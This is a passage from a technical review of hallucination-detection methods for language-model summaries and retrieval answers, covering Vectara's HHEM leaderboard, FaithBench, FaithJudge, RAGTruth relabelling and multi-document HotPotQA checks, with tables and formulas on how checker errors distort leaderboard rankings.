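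The new board also uses a different checker, HHEM-2.3, which Vectara sells through its online service. Researchers outside the company mostly test HHEM-2.1-Open, a model with 110 million parameters that anyone can download. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the two. HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% of the unfaithful summaries in every part of a set from RAGTruth, while the open model never caught more than 37.7%. On long broadcast interviews from TofuEval, balanced accuracy was 78.2% for HHEM-2.3 and 62.6% for the open model.

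These figures come from Vectara, which sells HHEM-2.3. Vectara trained the open model partly on RAGTruth's training examples, and if it did the same with HHEM-2.3, the RAGTruth results may overstate the accuracy of both models. The comparison also gives little idea of how HHEM-2.3 performs on the longest articles on the new leaderboard, because its cutoff between short and long documents was at most 4,608 characters, which is under a thousand words.

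Vectara has a commercial interest in the ranking. It sells HHEM-2.3 and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it recommends both at the end of its announcement of the new board. This does not show that the ranking favours anyone, and its own researchers have published some of the least flattering results on HHEM. But Vectara keeps the new articles private, which prevents developers from training on them and outsiders from checking the summaries against them to count HHEM's mistakes.

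### What a ranking inherits from its checker

Suppose a language model writes unfaithful summaries at a true rate $r$. The checker catches a share $s$ of them (its recall) and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the faithful ones. The rate that appears on the leaderboard is then

$$sr + f(1-r).$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for every model and $s$ is larger than $f$, the checker's errors change the rates but not the order of the models. The gap between two models shrinks to $s-f$ times its true size, a factor equal to twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. A checker with a balanced accuracy of 75% therefore halves every gap, and one that guesses removes them all. Small gaps, once shrunk, are hard to distinguish from the random variation between one set of articles and another.

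Checker errors that vary from model to model do more damage because they can reverse the ranking. In a hypothetical example, one model is unfaithful in 10% of its summaries and another in 6%, and the checker catches 60% of each model's unfaithful summaries. The worse model copies its wording from the article, so the checker flags only 1% of its faithful summaries. The better one paraphrases freely, so the checker flags 6% of its faithful summaries. The leaderboard would show 6.9% for the worse model and 9.2% for the better one. As with precision, false alarms do the most harm when unfaithful summaries are rare.

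This makes the high rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro hard to interpret. These models may introduce more errors when they summarise. They may also draw more inferences, which Vectara's instructions forbid but a reader might find harmless, or they may word faithful summaries in ways that HHEM misjudges. Telling these explanations apart would require human labels.

Tamber and colleagues show how much the rate of flagged responses depends on the checker. They had three LLM judges assess the same 511 responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI's o3-mini flagged 52, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71, and Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 31 of its own responses. The ranking of these three models varied much less from judge to judge. Llama 4 Maverick came last under every judge, and only the order of the other two changed.

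### How FaithBench was built

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected human labels for summaries from Vectara's original leaderboard. They chose ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, mostly in the smaller, cheaper versions because more people use them.

People can label only a few hundred summaries, so the researchers wanted to avoid spending that effort on obvious errors. They looked for summaries on which five detectors disagreed: HHEM-2.1-Open, two Google classifiers called True-NLI and TrueTeacher, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as LLM judges. They kept the 115 articles with the most disputed summaries, at least seven out of ten per article. They then removed articles that were garbled or required knowledge of European sports, which left 75 articles and 750 summaries.

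Some of the articles can easily mislead a model. One combines a sentence about "Hourglass", a song by the electronic duo Disclosure, with a sentence about *Hourglass*, an album by the singer James Taylor. GPT-4o's summary described the song as part of the album, which the text does not say.

Eleven annotators, about half graduate students and half machine learning engineers, marked every doubtful phrase in each summary and gave it one of three labels. A summary with no marked phrases counts as consistent, and any other summary gets the worst label given to any of its phrases.

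| Label | Meaning | Article | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | The article contradicts it, or neither the article nor common knowledge supports it | Penguins cannot fly. | No birds can fly. |
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is an error | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late. | The train was almost 3 hours late. |
| Benign | The article does not contain it, but common knowledge or sensible inference supports it | President Biden visited Japan today. | Joe Biden was in Japan today. |
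| Consistent | The article supports everything | – | – |

Benign additions are unfaithful but not false, and a model's rank can depend on whether they are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third place, at 48%, when Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted summaries. It fell to seventh when they also counted questionable and benign ones, because in 21% of its summaries the worst label was benign.

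Two or three annotators labelled each summary independently, then discussed their disagreements and could change their labels. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like Fleiss' kappa. The final alpha was 0.75 for consistent against unwanted and 0.68 when benign was added as a third category. Before the discussions, it had been as low as 0 in places. The final figures therefore show that experts can usually agree on a label after discussion, which is easier than agreeing independently.

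### Why the scores are low by design

When the five detectors disagree about a summary, at least one of them is wrong. In a three-to-two split, 60% of the verdicts are right if the majority is right, and 40% if it is wrong. In a four-to-one split, the figures are 80% and 20%. Most summaries that all five detectors judged correctly never reached the annotators.

A FaithBench score therefore doesn't measure a checker's accuracy on ordinary text. Suppose a checker is right about 95% of easy summaries and 55% of hard ones, and one summary in ten is hard. It would be right 91% of the time in normal use but score close to 55% on a test made only of hard summaries. Such a test also inflates the language models' error rates. Even GPT-4o, which had the lowest rate of unwanted summaries in FaithBench, had a rate of 40%.

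The selection puts the five detectors used to make it at a disadvantage: HHEM-2.1-Open, True-NLI, TrueTeacher and the two GPT judges with the prompt used for the selection. At least one of the five must be wrong about each disputed summary, while a detector not used in the selection could in principle be right about every one. Close relatives of the five that make the same mistakes probably share some of the disadvantage.

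This handicap doesn't explain all the low scores. Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as unfaithful and the rest as faithful. HHEM-2.1-Open had a balanced accuracy of 52.0%, barely better than guessing. But AlignScore's larger version also scored 52.0% and MiniCheck-FT5 scored 50.1%, and neither was used in the selection. RAGAS scored highest, at 62.3%. It splits an answer into claims and, in this test, used GPT-4o to check them.

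The detectors mostly erred by passing unwanted summaries as consistent, which accounted for over 70% of the wrong verdicts for nine of the 13. The MiniCheck models flagged summaries more readily and raised more false alarms. On articles like these, a leaderboard that used a typical detector would make language models look considerably more faithful than they are.

### The comparison on four datasets

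Tamber and colleagues compared FaithBench with three sets of summaries not selected for disagreement among these detectors: a part of AggreFact with summaries by models from before ChatGPT, RAGTruth's news summaries, and TofuEval's summaries of council meetings. From FaithBench, they left out the questionable and benign cases and used only summaries that most annotators had called unwanted or consistent. This makes the labels cleaner than in the original test.

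The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the methods. The judges are zero-shot, meaning their prompts contain instructions but no labelled examples. Two of the prompts come from earlier work, one from a 2023 study by Zheheng Luo and colleagues and one from Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard.

| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
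| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| AlignScore-large, whole summary | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, whole summary | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, FACTS prompt | 79.3 | 81.6 | 70.1 | 66.6 | 74.4 |
| o3-mini, FACTS prompt | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o, Luo prompt | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

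GPT-4o has the highest average of any method tested, at 77.4%. FaithBench pulls the averages down. Over the other three datasets alone, GPT-4o would average 82.4%, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 79.4% and HHEM-2.1-Open 70.1%. These figures are fairer for someone choosing a checker, though HHEM-2.1-Open is still about 12 points behind GPT-4o. HHEM-2.1-Open is the smallest model in the comparison, but it scores higher than several larger ones.

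Its weakest result outside FaithBench is on RAGTruth, although its training included examples from that dataset. A checker with 64.4% balanced accuracy shows only 29% of the true difference between two models, according to the formula for leaderboard gaps. Tamber and colleagues write that the original leaderboard used HHEM-2.1-Open, but the leaderboard's page in August 2025 gave the name only as HHEM-2.1. Bao and colleagues separately tested a model called HHEM-2.1, which scored 55.3% on FaithBench, slightly better than HHEM-2.1-Open.

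Splitting summaries into claims raised HHEM-2.1-Open's score on FaithBench from 52.6% to 66.7%. Part of the gain may come from removing the selection handicap, since checking one claim at a time gives different verdicts from those used in the selection. But AlignScore-large, which had no such handicap, rose by almost as much, from 50.3% to 62.8%, so splitting itself probably caused most of the gain. On the council meetings, however, splitting lowered HHEM-2.1-Open's score by 8.5 points. Over all four datasets, its gain was only 1.3 points, about what other checkers gained from splitting on LLM-AggreFact.

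The best zero-shot judge on FaithBench was o3-mini with the FACTS prompt, which scored 68.8% in high-effort mode, where the model reasons for longer before answering. The same model scored 63.3% with the Luo prompt, so the wording of the prompt changed the score by more than five points. Bao and colleagues had found the reverse on FaithBench, where a simple prompt from Luo and colleagues beat a step-by-step version of the FACTS prompt for all four OpenAI models they tried. Bao and colleagues used different versions of the prompts and treated debatable labels differently, so it is risky to assume that the best prompt in one test will be the best in another.

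### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues got much better results by giving the judge human labels. Their method, FaithJudge, uses the ten labelled summaries that FaithBench has for every article. The judge decides whether one summary is faithful after receiving the article and the other nine summaries, along with the phrases annotators marked in those nine, the annotators' labels and the related passages in the article.

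With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%:

| Human label | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 | 67 |
| Benign | 34 | 50 | 84 |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 | 203 |

The judge caught 81% of the unwanted summaries and flagged 13% of the consistent ones, which gives the balanced accuracy of 84.0%. It flagged about half of the questionable summaries and passed most of the benign ones. If those two groups also count as unfaithful, balanced accuracy is 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for the same judge without examples.

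The judge still misses more errors than it falsely flags. It flagged somewhat fewer summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen, three of the weaker models, than annotators had labelled unwanted. Showing it more annotated summaries helped it catch more errors but also caused slightly more false alarms. Some of the remaining mismatches may be annotation mistakes, since Tamber and colleagues noticed wrong labels in FaithBench.

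The method also helped on RAGTruth, which contains answers from six language models to each task. Balanced accuracy rose from 80.3% to 84.9% on summaries and from 81.6% to 85.4% on question answering. It rose most, from 75.1% to 85.1%, when models described a business from a table of data.

To compare rankings, Tamber and colleagues counted inversions, which are pairs of models that two rankings put in opposite order. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a random order would reverse about 22 of them. Compared with the ranking from all three kinds of human-marked error, FaithJudge had six inversions and the HHEM leaderboard had 16. However, in the ranks that Bao and colleagues printed for the same ten models, the human labels and the leaderboard differ by only five inversions. This may be because Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label from any annotator, while Tamber and colleagues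 used the majority label. The leaderboard may also have changed in the meantime. With only 75 articles per model, a few summaries can also change neighbouring ranks. GPT-4o ranked ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo on unwanted errors by three summaries. FaithJudge did better in Tamber and colleagues' comparison, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

FaithJudge works because different models tend to make mistakes about the same parts of an article. If annotators have marked as an error the claim that Disclosure's song is on James Taylor's album, the judge can check for that error when another model summarises the "Hourglass" text. The labels also show how strict the annotators were about matters such as rounding and added first names. Most of this help applies only to summaries of the same article, so errors marked in a summary about a song don't help the judge predict where a summary of a hospital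 leaflet is likely to go wrong.

A leaderboard can meet that condition because every new model summarises the same articles, so the labels can be reused. Tamber and colleagues have started such a leaderboard with articles from FaithBench and tasks from RAGTruth. A working retrieval system can't meet it, because the system fetches different passages for each question, and people would have to label several answers to that question before the judge could assess the next one. Even on a leaderboard, the labels may lose value over time. They cover mistakes made by models from 2023 and 2024, and if a newer model gets a different part of the article wrong, the judge will have no example of that error.

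## RAGTruth and TRIVIA+: false alarms and missed errors in retrieved answers

RAGTruth, which supplies some of the tasks on FaithJudge's leaderboard, is also a popular test for checkers that work without such labelled examples. Cheng Niu and colleagues published it in 2024. It contains 17,790 responses to 2,965 prompts, and annotators marked the phrases in each response that the source does not support. Each prompt calls for an answer to a question about retrieved passages, a summary of a news article, or a description of a business from a table of data (data-to-text). Six models answered every prompt: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. According to *LUMINA* (2025), 15,090 responses are for training detectors and 2,700 are for testing them.

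A response counts as unfaithful if it contains even one marked phrase, so a long description with one wrong opening hour gets the same label as an entirely invented answer.

### Precision and recall by task

*Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System* (Yang and Huang, 2026) gives results for 14 existing detectors on each of the three tasks. It also proposes a rival method, which uses a graph to group related passages before an NLI model processes them. The table gives precision (P) and recall (R), in percent, for nine of the existing detectors.

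| Detector | Questions, P | Questions, R | Data-to-text, P | Data-to-text, R | Summaries, P | Summaries, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 20.4 | 73.1 | 64.6 | 99.5 | 22.7 | 98.5 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 25.7 | 38.1 | 64.7 | 84.5 | 47.2 | 45.1 |
| AlignScore-large | 39.1 | 33.8 | 71.6 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 20.6 |
| TrueTeacher | 31.5 | 32.5 | 78.4 | 55.3 | 49.3 | 33.8 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 18.8 | 84.4 | 65.1 | 95.5 | 23.4 | 89.2 |
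| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 33.2 | 90.6 | 64.3 | 100.0 | 31.5 | 97.6 |
| Luna | 37.8 | 80.0 | 64.9 | 91.2 | 40.0 | 76.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 61.6 | 76.3 | 85.4 | 91.0 | 64.0 | 54.9 |
| RAG-HAT | 76.5 | 73.1 | 92.9 | 90.3 | 77.7 | 59.8 |

The last three detectors learned from labelled hallucinations. The fine-tuned Llama model and RAG-HAT, which comes from an overlapping team, both used RAGTruth's training responses.

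Among the general checkers, HHEM and the prompted GPT models catch most unfaithful responses on questions and summaries, but most of the responses they flag are faithful. MiniCheck-FT5, AlignScore and TrueTeacher miss more than half of the unfaithful responses on these tasks, and most of the responses they flag on questions are also faithful. Every detector has far higher precision on data-to-text, but much of that improvement comes from the higher base rate of unfaithful responses.

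### From precision to false alarms

Provenance, another checker in the comparison, flagged every question-answering response, so its recall was 100% and its precision was the base rate of unfaithful responses, 17.8%. Provenance and GPT-4 Turbo both flagged every data-to-text response, so their precision of 64.3% is the base rate for that task. Based on Provenance's combined results, the base rate for summaries is about 23%.

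With the base rate known, precision and recall together give the false-alarm rate, the share of faithful responses that a checker flags. Take 1,000 question-answering responses, of which 178 are unfaithful and 822 faithful. HHEM catches 73.1% of the unfaithful ones, or 130. These make up 20.4% of everything it flags, so it flags about 638 responses in all, and 508 of those are faithful. That is 62% of the 822 faithful responses. In general, if $r$ is the base rate, $s$ the recall and $P$ the precision, the false-alarm rate is

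$$f = s \cdot \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}.$$

HHEM therefore passes only 38% of the faithful responses. Averaged with its recall of 73.1%, this gives a balanced accuracy of about 56%. The same calculation for the other detectors gives these balanced accuracies, in percent:

| Detector | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 57 | 51 | 65 |
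| AlignScore-large | 61 | 58 | 58 |
| TrueTeacher | 59 | 64 | 62 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 53 | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 76 | 50 | 68 |
| Luna | 76 | 51 | 71 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 83 | 81 | 73 |
| RAG-HAT | 84 | 89 | 77 |

Yang and Huang rank detectors on RAGTruth by F1, which gives very different results on data-to-text. Flagging every description gives a precision of 64.3% and a recall of 100%, so the F1 is 78.3. HHEM also scores 78.3, although it flags about 98% of the faithful descriptions. TrueTeacher scores only 64.9 because it misses many errors, but it flags just 27% of the faithful descriptions and has the best balanced accuracy of any detector in the table that did not learn from labelled hallucinations. Someone choosing a checker by F1 would therefore prefer HHEM to TrueTeacher, even though HHEM flags almost everything on this task.

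Combining the tasks can also inflate a checker's score. MiniCheck-FT5's precision and recall over all 2,700 responses imply a balanced accuracy of about 68%, higher than on any one task. It flags data-to-text responses much more often than the others, and data-to-text responses are also more often unfaithful. The combined score therefore partly reflects its ability to tell the tasks apart, which doesn't help a system that only answers questions.

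There is also a problem with the results for Yang and Huang's own method, which has a reported precision of 39.7% and recall of 42.4% on data-to-text. Out of 1,000 descriptions, it would flag 687 and catch 273 of the 643 unfaithful ones. The other 414 flags would be false alarms, but there are only 357 faithful descriptions. Either the method ran on different responses from the other detectors or the figures contain a mistake. Its F1 of 85.8 on questions, by far the highest in the comparison, is therefore hard to interpret.

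### The same checkers in other tests

Other tests of HHEM gave quite different results. In Vectara's own tests, HHEM-2.1-Open caught at most 37.7% of the unfaithful responses in any part of RAGTruth, while Yang and Huang report that it caught at least 73% on every task. On RAGTruth's summaries, Tamber and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 64.4%, well above the 50% implied by Yang and Huang's figures. All three tests used the same open model, so the testers probably used different thresholds or prepared the text differently. HHEM raised very many false alarms in Yang and Huang's configuration, but in another it could miss many unfaithful responses instead.

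MiniCheck-FT5 also did better on LLM-AggreFact, where its balanced accuracy on RAGTruth was 78.0%. In that benchmark, checkers judge one sentence at a time, as MiniCheck's developers intended, while Yang and Huang score whole responses. A whole response gives a checker more chances to miss an error or reject a fair paraphrase.

Larger general checkers can evidently reach the level of fine-tuned models on news summaries without training on RAGTruth's labels. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which was trained on data written by a language model, had a balanced accuracy of 79.4% on the summaries in Tamber and colleagues' comparison, compared with 73% for the fine-tuned Llama model and 77% for RAG-HAT. The studies used different settings, so the two-point gap over RAG-HAT means little.

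### What in-domain training adds

In-domain training, here on labelled responses from RAGTruth itself, helps most with data-to-text. The fine-tuned Llama model and RAG-HAT reach 81% and 89% on that task, while no other detector in the table exceeds 64%. A model trained on pairs of ordinary sentences has seen few tables, where the evidence for a sentence about parking may be a field name and the word "false". Its training data also doesn't show how RAGTruth's annotators treated a blank field or a vague word such as "popular". A detector trained on thousands of RAGTruth's labelled examples learns both the format and how the annotators label such cases.

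For question answering, the main benefit of training on RAGTruth is fewer false alarms. GPT-4 Turbo caught 90.6% of the unfaithful answers, more than either of the detectors trained on RAGTruth, but it also flagged 39% of the faithful ones. The fine-tuned Llama model flagged 10% of the faithful answers and RAG-HAT 5%. But if only 5% of a system's answers were unfaithful, even RAG-HAT's precision would fall from 76.5% to about 44%, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. HHEM's precision would fall to about 6%.

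Training on some RAGTruth examples is not enough by itself to make a model reliable. Vectara trained HHEM-2.1-Open partly on them, yet it still performs close to chance in Yang and Huang's results. It is much smaller than the other two models, and the wrong threshold can also cancel the benefit of training. Luna, which also learned from labelled hallucinations, wrongly flags 89% of the faithful data-to-text responses.

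The gains from in-domain training may not carry over to other data. RAGTruth's test responses come from the same six models and the same kinds of source as its training responses, so a detector can learn mistakes typical of Llama 2. A company whose system uses a 2026 model and the company's own manuals would have to label that system's answers to get a comparable benefit.

### Questions, conversations and long documents

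The task also matters on HaluEval, where the base rate is about 50% for every task. Faujdar and Kadvani ran one NLI model on all three tasks with a separate threshold for each:

| HaluEval task | AUC | Precision | Recall | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.795 | 86.5% | 62.5% | 10% |
| Dialogue | 0.713 | 60.0% | 78.1% | 52% |
| Summaries | 0.567 | 53.3% | 71.2% | 62% |

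On questions, the model mostly missed errors, such as the invented statement that the retailer Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama. In conversations it caught more errors but flagged about half of the faithful replies. It nearly failed on summaries, largely because it processed only the start of each document. Even with the documents split into chunks, it did much worse than on questions, so length is only part of the difficulty. Many of the wrong summaries are long and accurate apart from one altered fact.

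Averaging the NLI score with a measure of the answer's similarity to the source raised the AUC to 0.873 on questions and 0.749 on dialogue, but only to 0.574 on summaries. Some of the gain on questions probably comes from the surface cues in HaluEval's wrong answers.

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, compared trained checkers with a method that needs no training. A language model, called the scorer, reads a finished answer twice, once with the retrieved context and once without it. Each time it gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word). For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the signal is the average difference

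$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl[\log p(y_t \mid \text{context}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{no context})\bigr],$$

where each probability also depends on the question and the words before token $y_t$. In the library example, the scorer should find "1931" much more likely after reading the passage that gives the opening year. The figure of 40,000 books appears in no passage, so the context should make little difference to its probability. A small difference therefore counts as a sign that the sentence is unsupported.

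The method can flag faithful sentences and miss invented ones. If the scorer learned a fact in training, a passage that states it makes a faithful sentence only slightly more likely, so the sentence looks unsupported. An invented sentence can also become more likely just because the passages are about the same subject.

Bouke tested the method on 600 RAGTruth responses, half of them unfaithful, and on sentences from TofuEval's council meetings and RAGBench, a set of short answers to questions. Because AUC does not depend on the base rate, these results are easier to compare between datasets than precision or F1:

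| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General NLI model, by chunk | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| Training-free signal | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| LLM judge, 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The training-free signal does about as well as a general NLI model, and trained checkers beat both. With a small 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, the signal needs about 1/47 of the LLM judge's computation, but its AUC on RAGTruth falls to 0.717. MiniCheck needs about 1.7 times as much computation as that small version and is far more accurate. The signal is therefore most useful to developers who cannot get a trained checker for their language or subject. Bouke also combined the other methods with a fuller version of the signal, which also removes one passage chunk at a time. This raised the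 NLI model's AUC on RAGTruth from 0.721 to 0.793 but did not help the LLM judge or the best version of MiniCheck.

The best amount of text to give a checker at once depends on the checker. MiniCheck's AUC on RAGTruth was 0.792 when it compared each sentence with one chunk at a time and 0.831 when it used the whole context. AlignScore also did better with the whole context, while the general NLI model did better with chunks. All of the methods did poorly on RAGBench, which has the longest contexts. Bouke cut contexts off at 1,800 tokens, which affected about a quarter of the RAGBench cases and may have removed the evidence for some supported sentences.

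Checking single sentences also lowers the base rate of unfaithful text. Half of Bouke's RAGTruth responses are unfaithful, but only 534 of their 4,191 sentences (13%) are. A checker that flags one faithful sentence in ten would raise 366 false alarms in this sample, compared with at most 534 correct flags. Sentence scores still help if the goal is only to find unfaithful responses. Ranking each response by its most suspicious sentence gave the training-free signal an AUC of 0.814, while ranking by the average over the response gave 0.736.

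### Errors the annotators missed

LLM judges often do well in such comparisons. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* tested responses from 37 language models on four datasets and found that GPT-4 as a judge gave the best overall results, while detection metrics often disagreed with human judgments. A simple LLM judge was also competitive on TRIVIA+, a 2026 benchmark. The TRIVIA+ paper includes experiments on noisy (sometimes incorrect) labels, which are common in RAGTruth.

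Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, relabelled nearly all of RAGTruth's test responses. A language model's judgements differed from the original labels on 1,546 of 2,675 responses. Two of the researchers then reviewed each of these and settled their differences by discussion. They found at least one unfaithful phrase in 676 responses that the original annotators had labelled clean, nearly four in ten of all such responses.

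Many of the missed errors are small. One source mentions 100 ill people, 95 passengers and five crew, and the response changes this to 100 passengers and five crew. Another response changes the name "Joe Doe" to "John Doe". Generalisations that go beyond the source make up the largest group, 39% of the new phrases. In one, the source describes a country as the easiest place to enter another from, and the response describes it as a common route for people joining a terrorist group.

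The new labels have weaknesses too. The reviewers looked only at cases where the language model disagreed with the original labels, so errors that both had missed stayed unmarked. In a spot check of 70 other cases, more than 98% of the labels were correct. The reviewers also helped develop RT4CHART, a detector that uses a language model to check claims, and what they count as an error may be close to what such a model flags.

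If the new labels are right, some of the flags counted as false alarms in the older results were correct. MiniCheck-FT5, for example, may have flagged some of the 676 responses and been scored as wrong. HHEM would gain much less on summaries and data-to-text, because it flags nearly everything there and so cannot separate faithful responses from unfaithful ones under any set of labels.

Relabelling also changes the base rate. About 35% of the test responses were unfaithful under the original labels, and Yu and colleagues count 1.68 times as many, which makes about 59%. Flagging everything would now give an F1 of about 0.74:

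| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 78.1% | 92.0% | 0.845 | about 78% |
| Vectara's commercial HHEM | 89.4% | 60.8% | 0.724 | about 75% |
| LettuceDetect | 90.7% | 54.5% | 0.681 | about 73% |

RT4CHART leads HHEM by 0.12 in F1 but by only about 0.03 in balanced accuracy. Most of its F1 advantage comes from flagging more responses in a set where most are unfaithful. The commercial HHEM flags only about 10% of the faithful responses but misses 39% of the unfaithful ones, the opposite kind of error from the open model in Yang and Huang's test.

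Wrong labels can also affect what a detector learns. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth, where annotators left many small errors unmarked, so it may have learned to ignore such errors. Its recall was only 23.3% on RAGTruth++, a set of 408 test responses in which another team's annotators raised the number of marked phrases from 86 to 865. But SelfCheckGPT, which does not learn from RAGTruth's labels, had a lower recall of 14.3%, so the training labels cannot be the whole explanation.

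The choice of judge can affect the results as much as the choice of labels. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the open model GLM-4.7 inside RT4CHART, recall on their relabelled set rose from 92.0% to 99.2% and precision fell from 78.1% to 66.3%. At a base rate of 59%, the false-alarm rate roughly doubled, from about 37% to about 72%.

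## HotPotQA-Derived: claims that need several documents

Many small checkers score each passage separately and keep the highest score, which causes some false alarms. Verifying a multi-hop claim requires combining two or more pieces of evidence. If those pieces are in different passages, every passage gets a low score and the checker flags a faithful answer.

### When no single passage is enough

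Yang and Huang illustrate the failure with the hypothesis that CityA is the capital of CountryA:

| Premise | Entailment score |
|---|---|
| CityA is a capital city. | 0.03 |
| CityA is a city of CountryA. | 0.12 |
| Both sentences together | 0.63 |

A checker that scores the sentences separately keeps a score of 0.12 and flags the claim. With the sentences joined, the claim passes a threshold of 0.5. The joined score is still well below 1, which is reasonable because a capital city in Germany isn't necessarily the capital of Germany. Munich, for example, is the capital of Bavaria. Most readers would probably still accept the conclusion about CityA, and the standard definition of entailment requires only that.

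One real example asks what football position the manager of the Chinese club Tianjin Quanjian used to hold. The expected answer is "Captain". No single passage identifies Fabio Cannavaro as both the club's manager and a former captain, and the highest score for any one passage was 0.115. Joining the two relevant passages raised the score to 0.842. Claim decomposition doesn't solve this problem, because the answer makes only one statement and Cannavaro's name appears in neither the question nor the answer.

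Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, measured the effect on HotPotQA, a 2018 set of questions about Wikipedia. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the evidence. The hypotheses included the right answer, so a good entailment model should have recognised the support. A single evidence paragraph scored only 0.103 on average. Longer premises might score higher simply because they contain more text, but Kumar found the opposite for pairs of paragraphs:

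| Premise | Average length | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Both evidence paragraphs | 148 words | 0.540 |
| One evidence paragraph and one irrelevant one | 172 words | 0.127 |
| Two irrelevant paragraphs | 198 words | 0.025 |

Lowering the threshold doesn't help much either. Even at 0.10, about 84% of the evidence paragraphs that contained the answer scored below it. The same model did well on SQuAD, a dataset whose questions need only one paragraph, where it gave evidence paragraphs an average score of 0.693 and irrelevant ones 0.015.

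Some systems use the same kind of entailment score to filter passages before a language model writes its answer, and Kumar tested whether to do this. On HotPotQA, a filter that scored each passage separately kept only 46% of the evidence paragraphs. The share of exactly right answers from a small language model fell from 47.0% with no filter to 33.6%. A developer who scores passages separately both to filter them and to check answers may therefore lose the evidence first and then flag the right answer.

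### A benchmark of two-document questions

Yang and Huang built HotPotQA-Derived from HotPotQA's "bridge" questions, in which one document identifies a person or thing and a second document gives the answer about them. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote 72,391 wrong answers at three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Wrong answers | Intended mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14,282 | Names the wrong person or thing, but of the right kind |
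| Medium | 45,863 | Partly correct, with a wrong detail |
| Hard | 12,246 | Combines correct facts incorrectly |

In the test, each question comes with either its right answer or a wrong one, chosen at random, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The documents stay separate, as they would in a retrieval system. The last two rows of the next table show two versions of Yang and Huang's own method, which groups related passages before scoring them.

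| Detector | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 55.1 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.9 |
| AlignScore-large | 52.4 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 50.9 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 84.3 | 80.1 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| TrueTeacher | 86.5 | 85.2 | 81.1 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 80.1 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| Grouping with HHEM | 80.6 | 82.9 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| Grouping with MiniCheck-FT5 | 86.9 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 85.6 |

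HHEM and AlignScore-large do little better than guessing. Split evidence would produce this result by making a checker give every answer a low score, so that it flags them all and is right half the time. But MiniCheck-FT5 and TrueTeacher exceed 80% without any grouping. MiniCheck-FT5 may do well because many of its training examples spread the evidence for a fact over two sentences. TrueTeacher has 11 billion parameters, far more than the other small checkers.

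The wording of the hypothesis could also explain HHEM's low score. HotPotQA's answers are often a bare name or noun, and Faujdar and Kadvani found that NLI models raise false alarms on such answers. Yang and Huang's method turns the question and answer into a full statement, and their GPT-4o prompt included both the question and the answer, but they don't say what input HHEM and the other entailment models received when run alone. If HHEM received only the word "Captain" as the hypothesis, it would probably have failed even when given both passages.

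The benchmark has some weaknesses. DeepSeek-V3 both wrote the wrong answers and screened them, marking 1,173 as doubtful. People checked all of these and found no mistakes, but they sampled only about one in 500 of the full set. The published prompt is the same for all three levels, and HotPotQA already grades its questions by difficulty, so the levels may partly reflect how hard the questions are. A plain text search might also do well, as word overlap did on HaluEval, because a right answer usually appears word for word in one of the documents and an invented one may not. The comparison doesn't include such a search.

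### Grouping passages before scoring

Yang and Huang's system cuts the documents into chunks of up to 256 tokens. A small embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar content are close together. The system links two chunks if the distance between them is no greater than the average over all pairs. It then finds the shortest route along these links between every pair of chunks and counts how many of these routes use each link.

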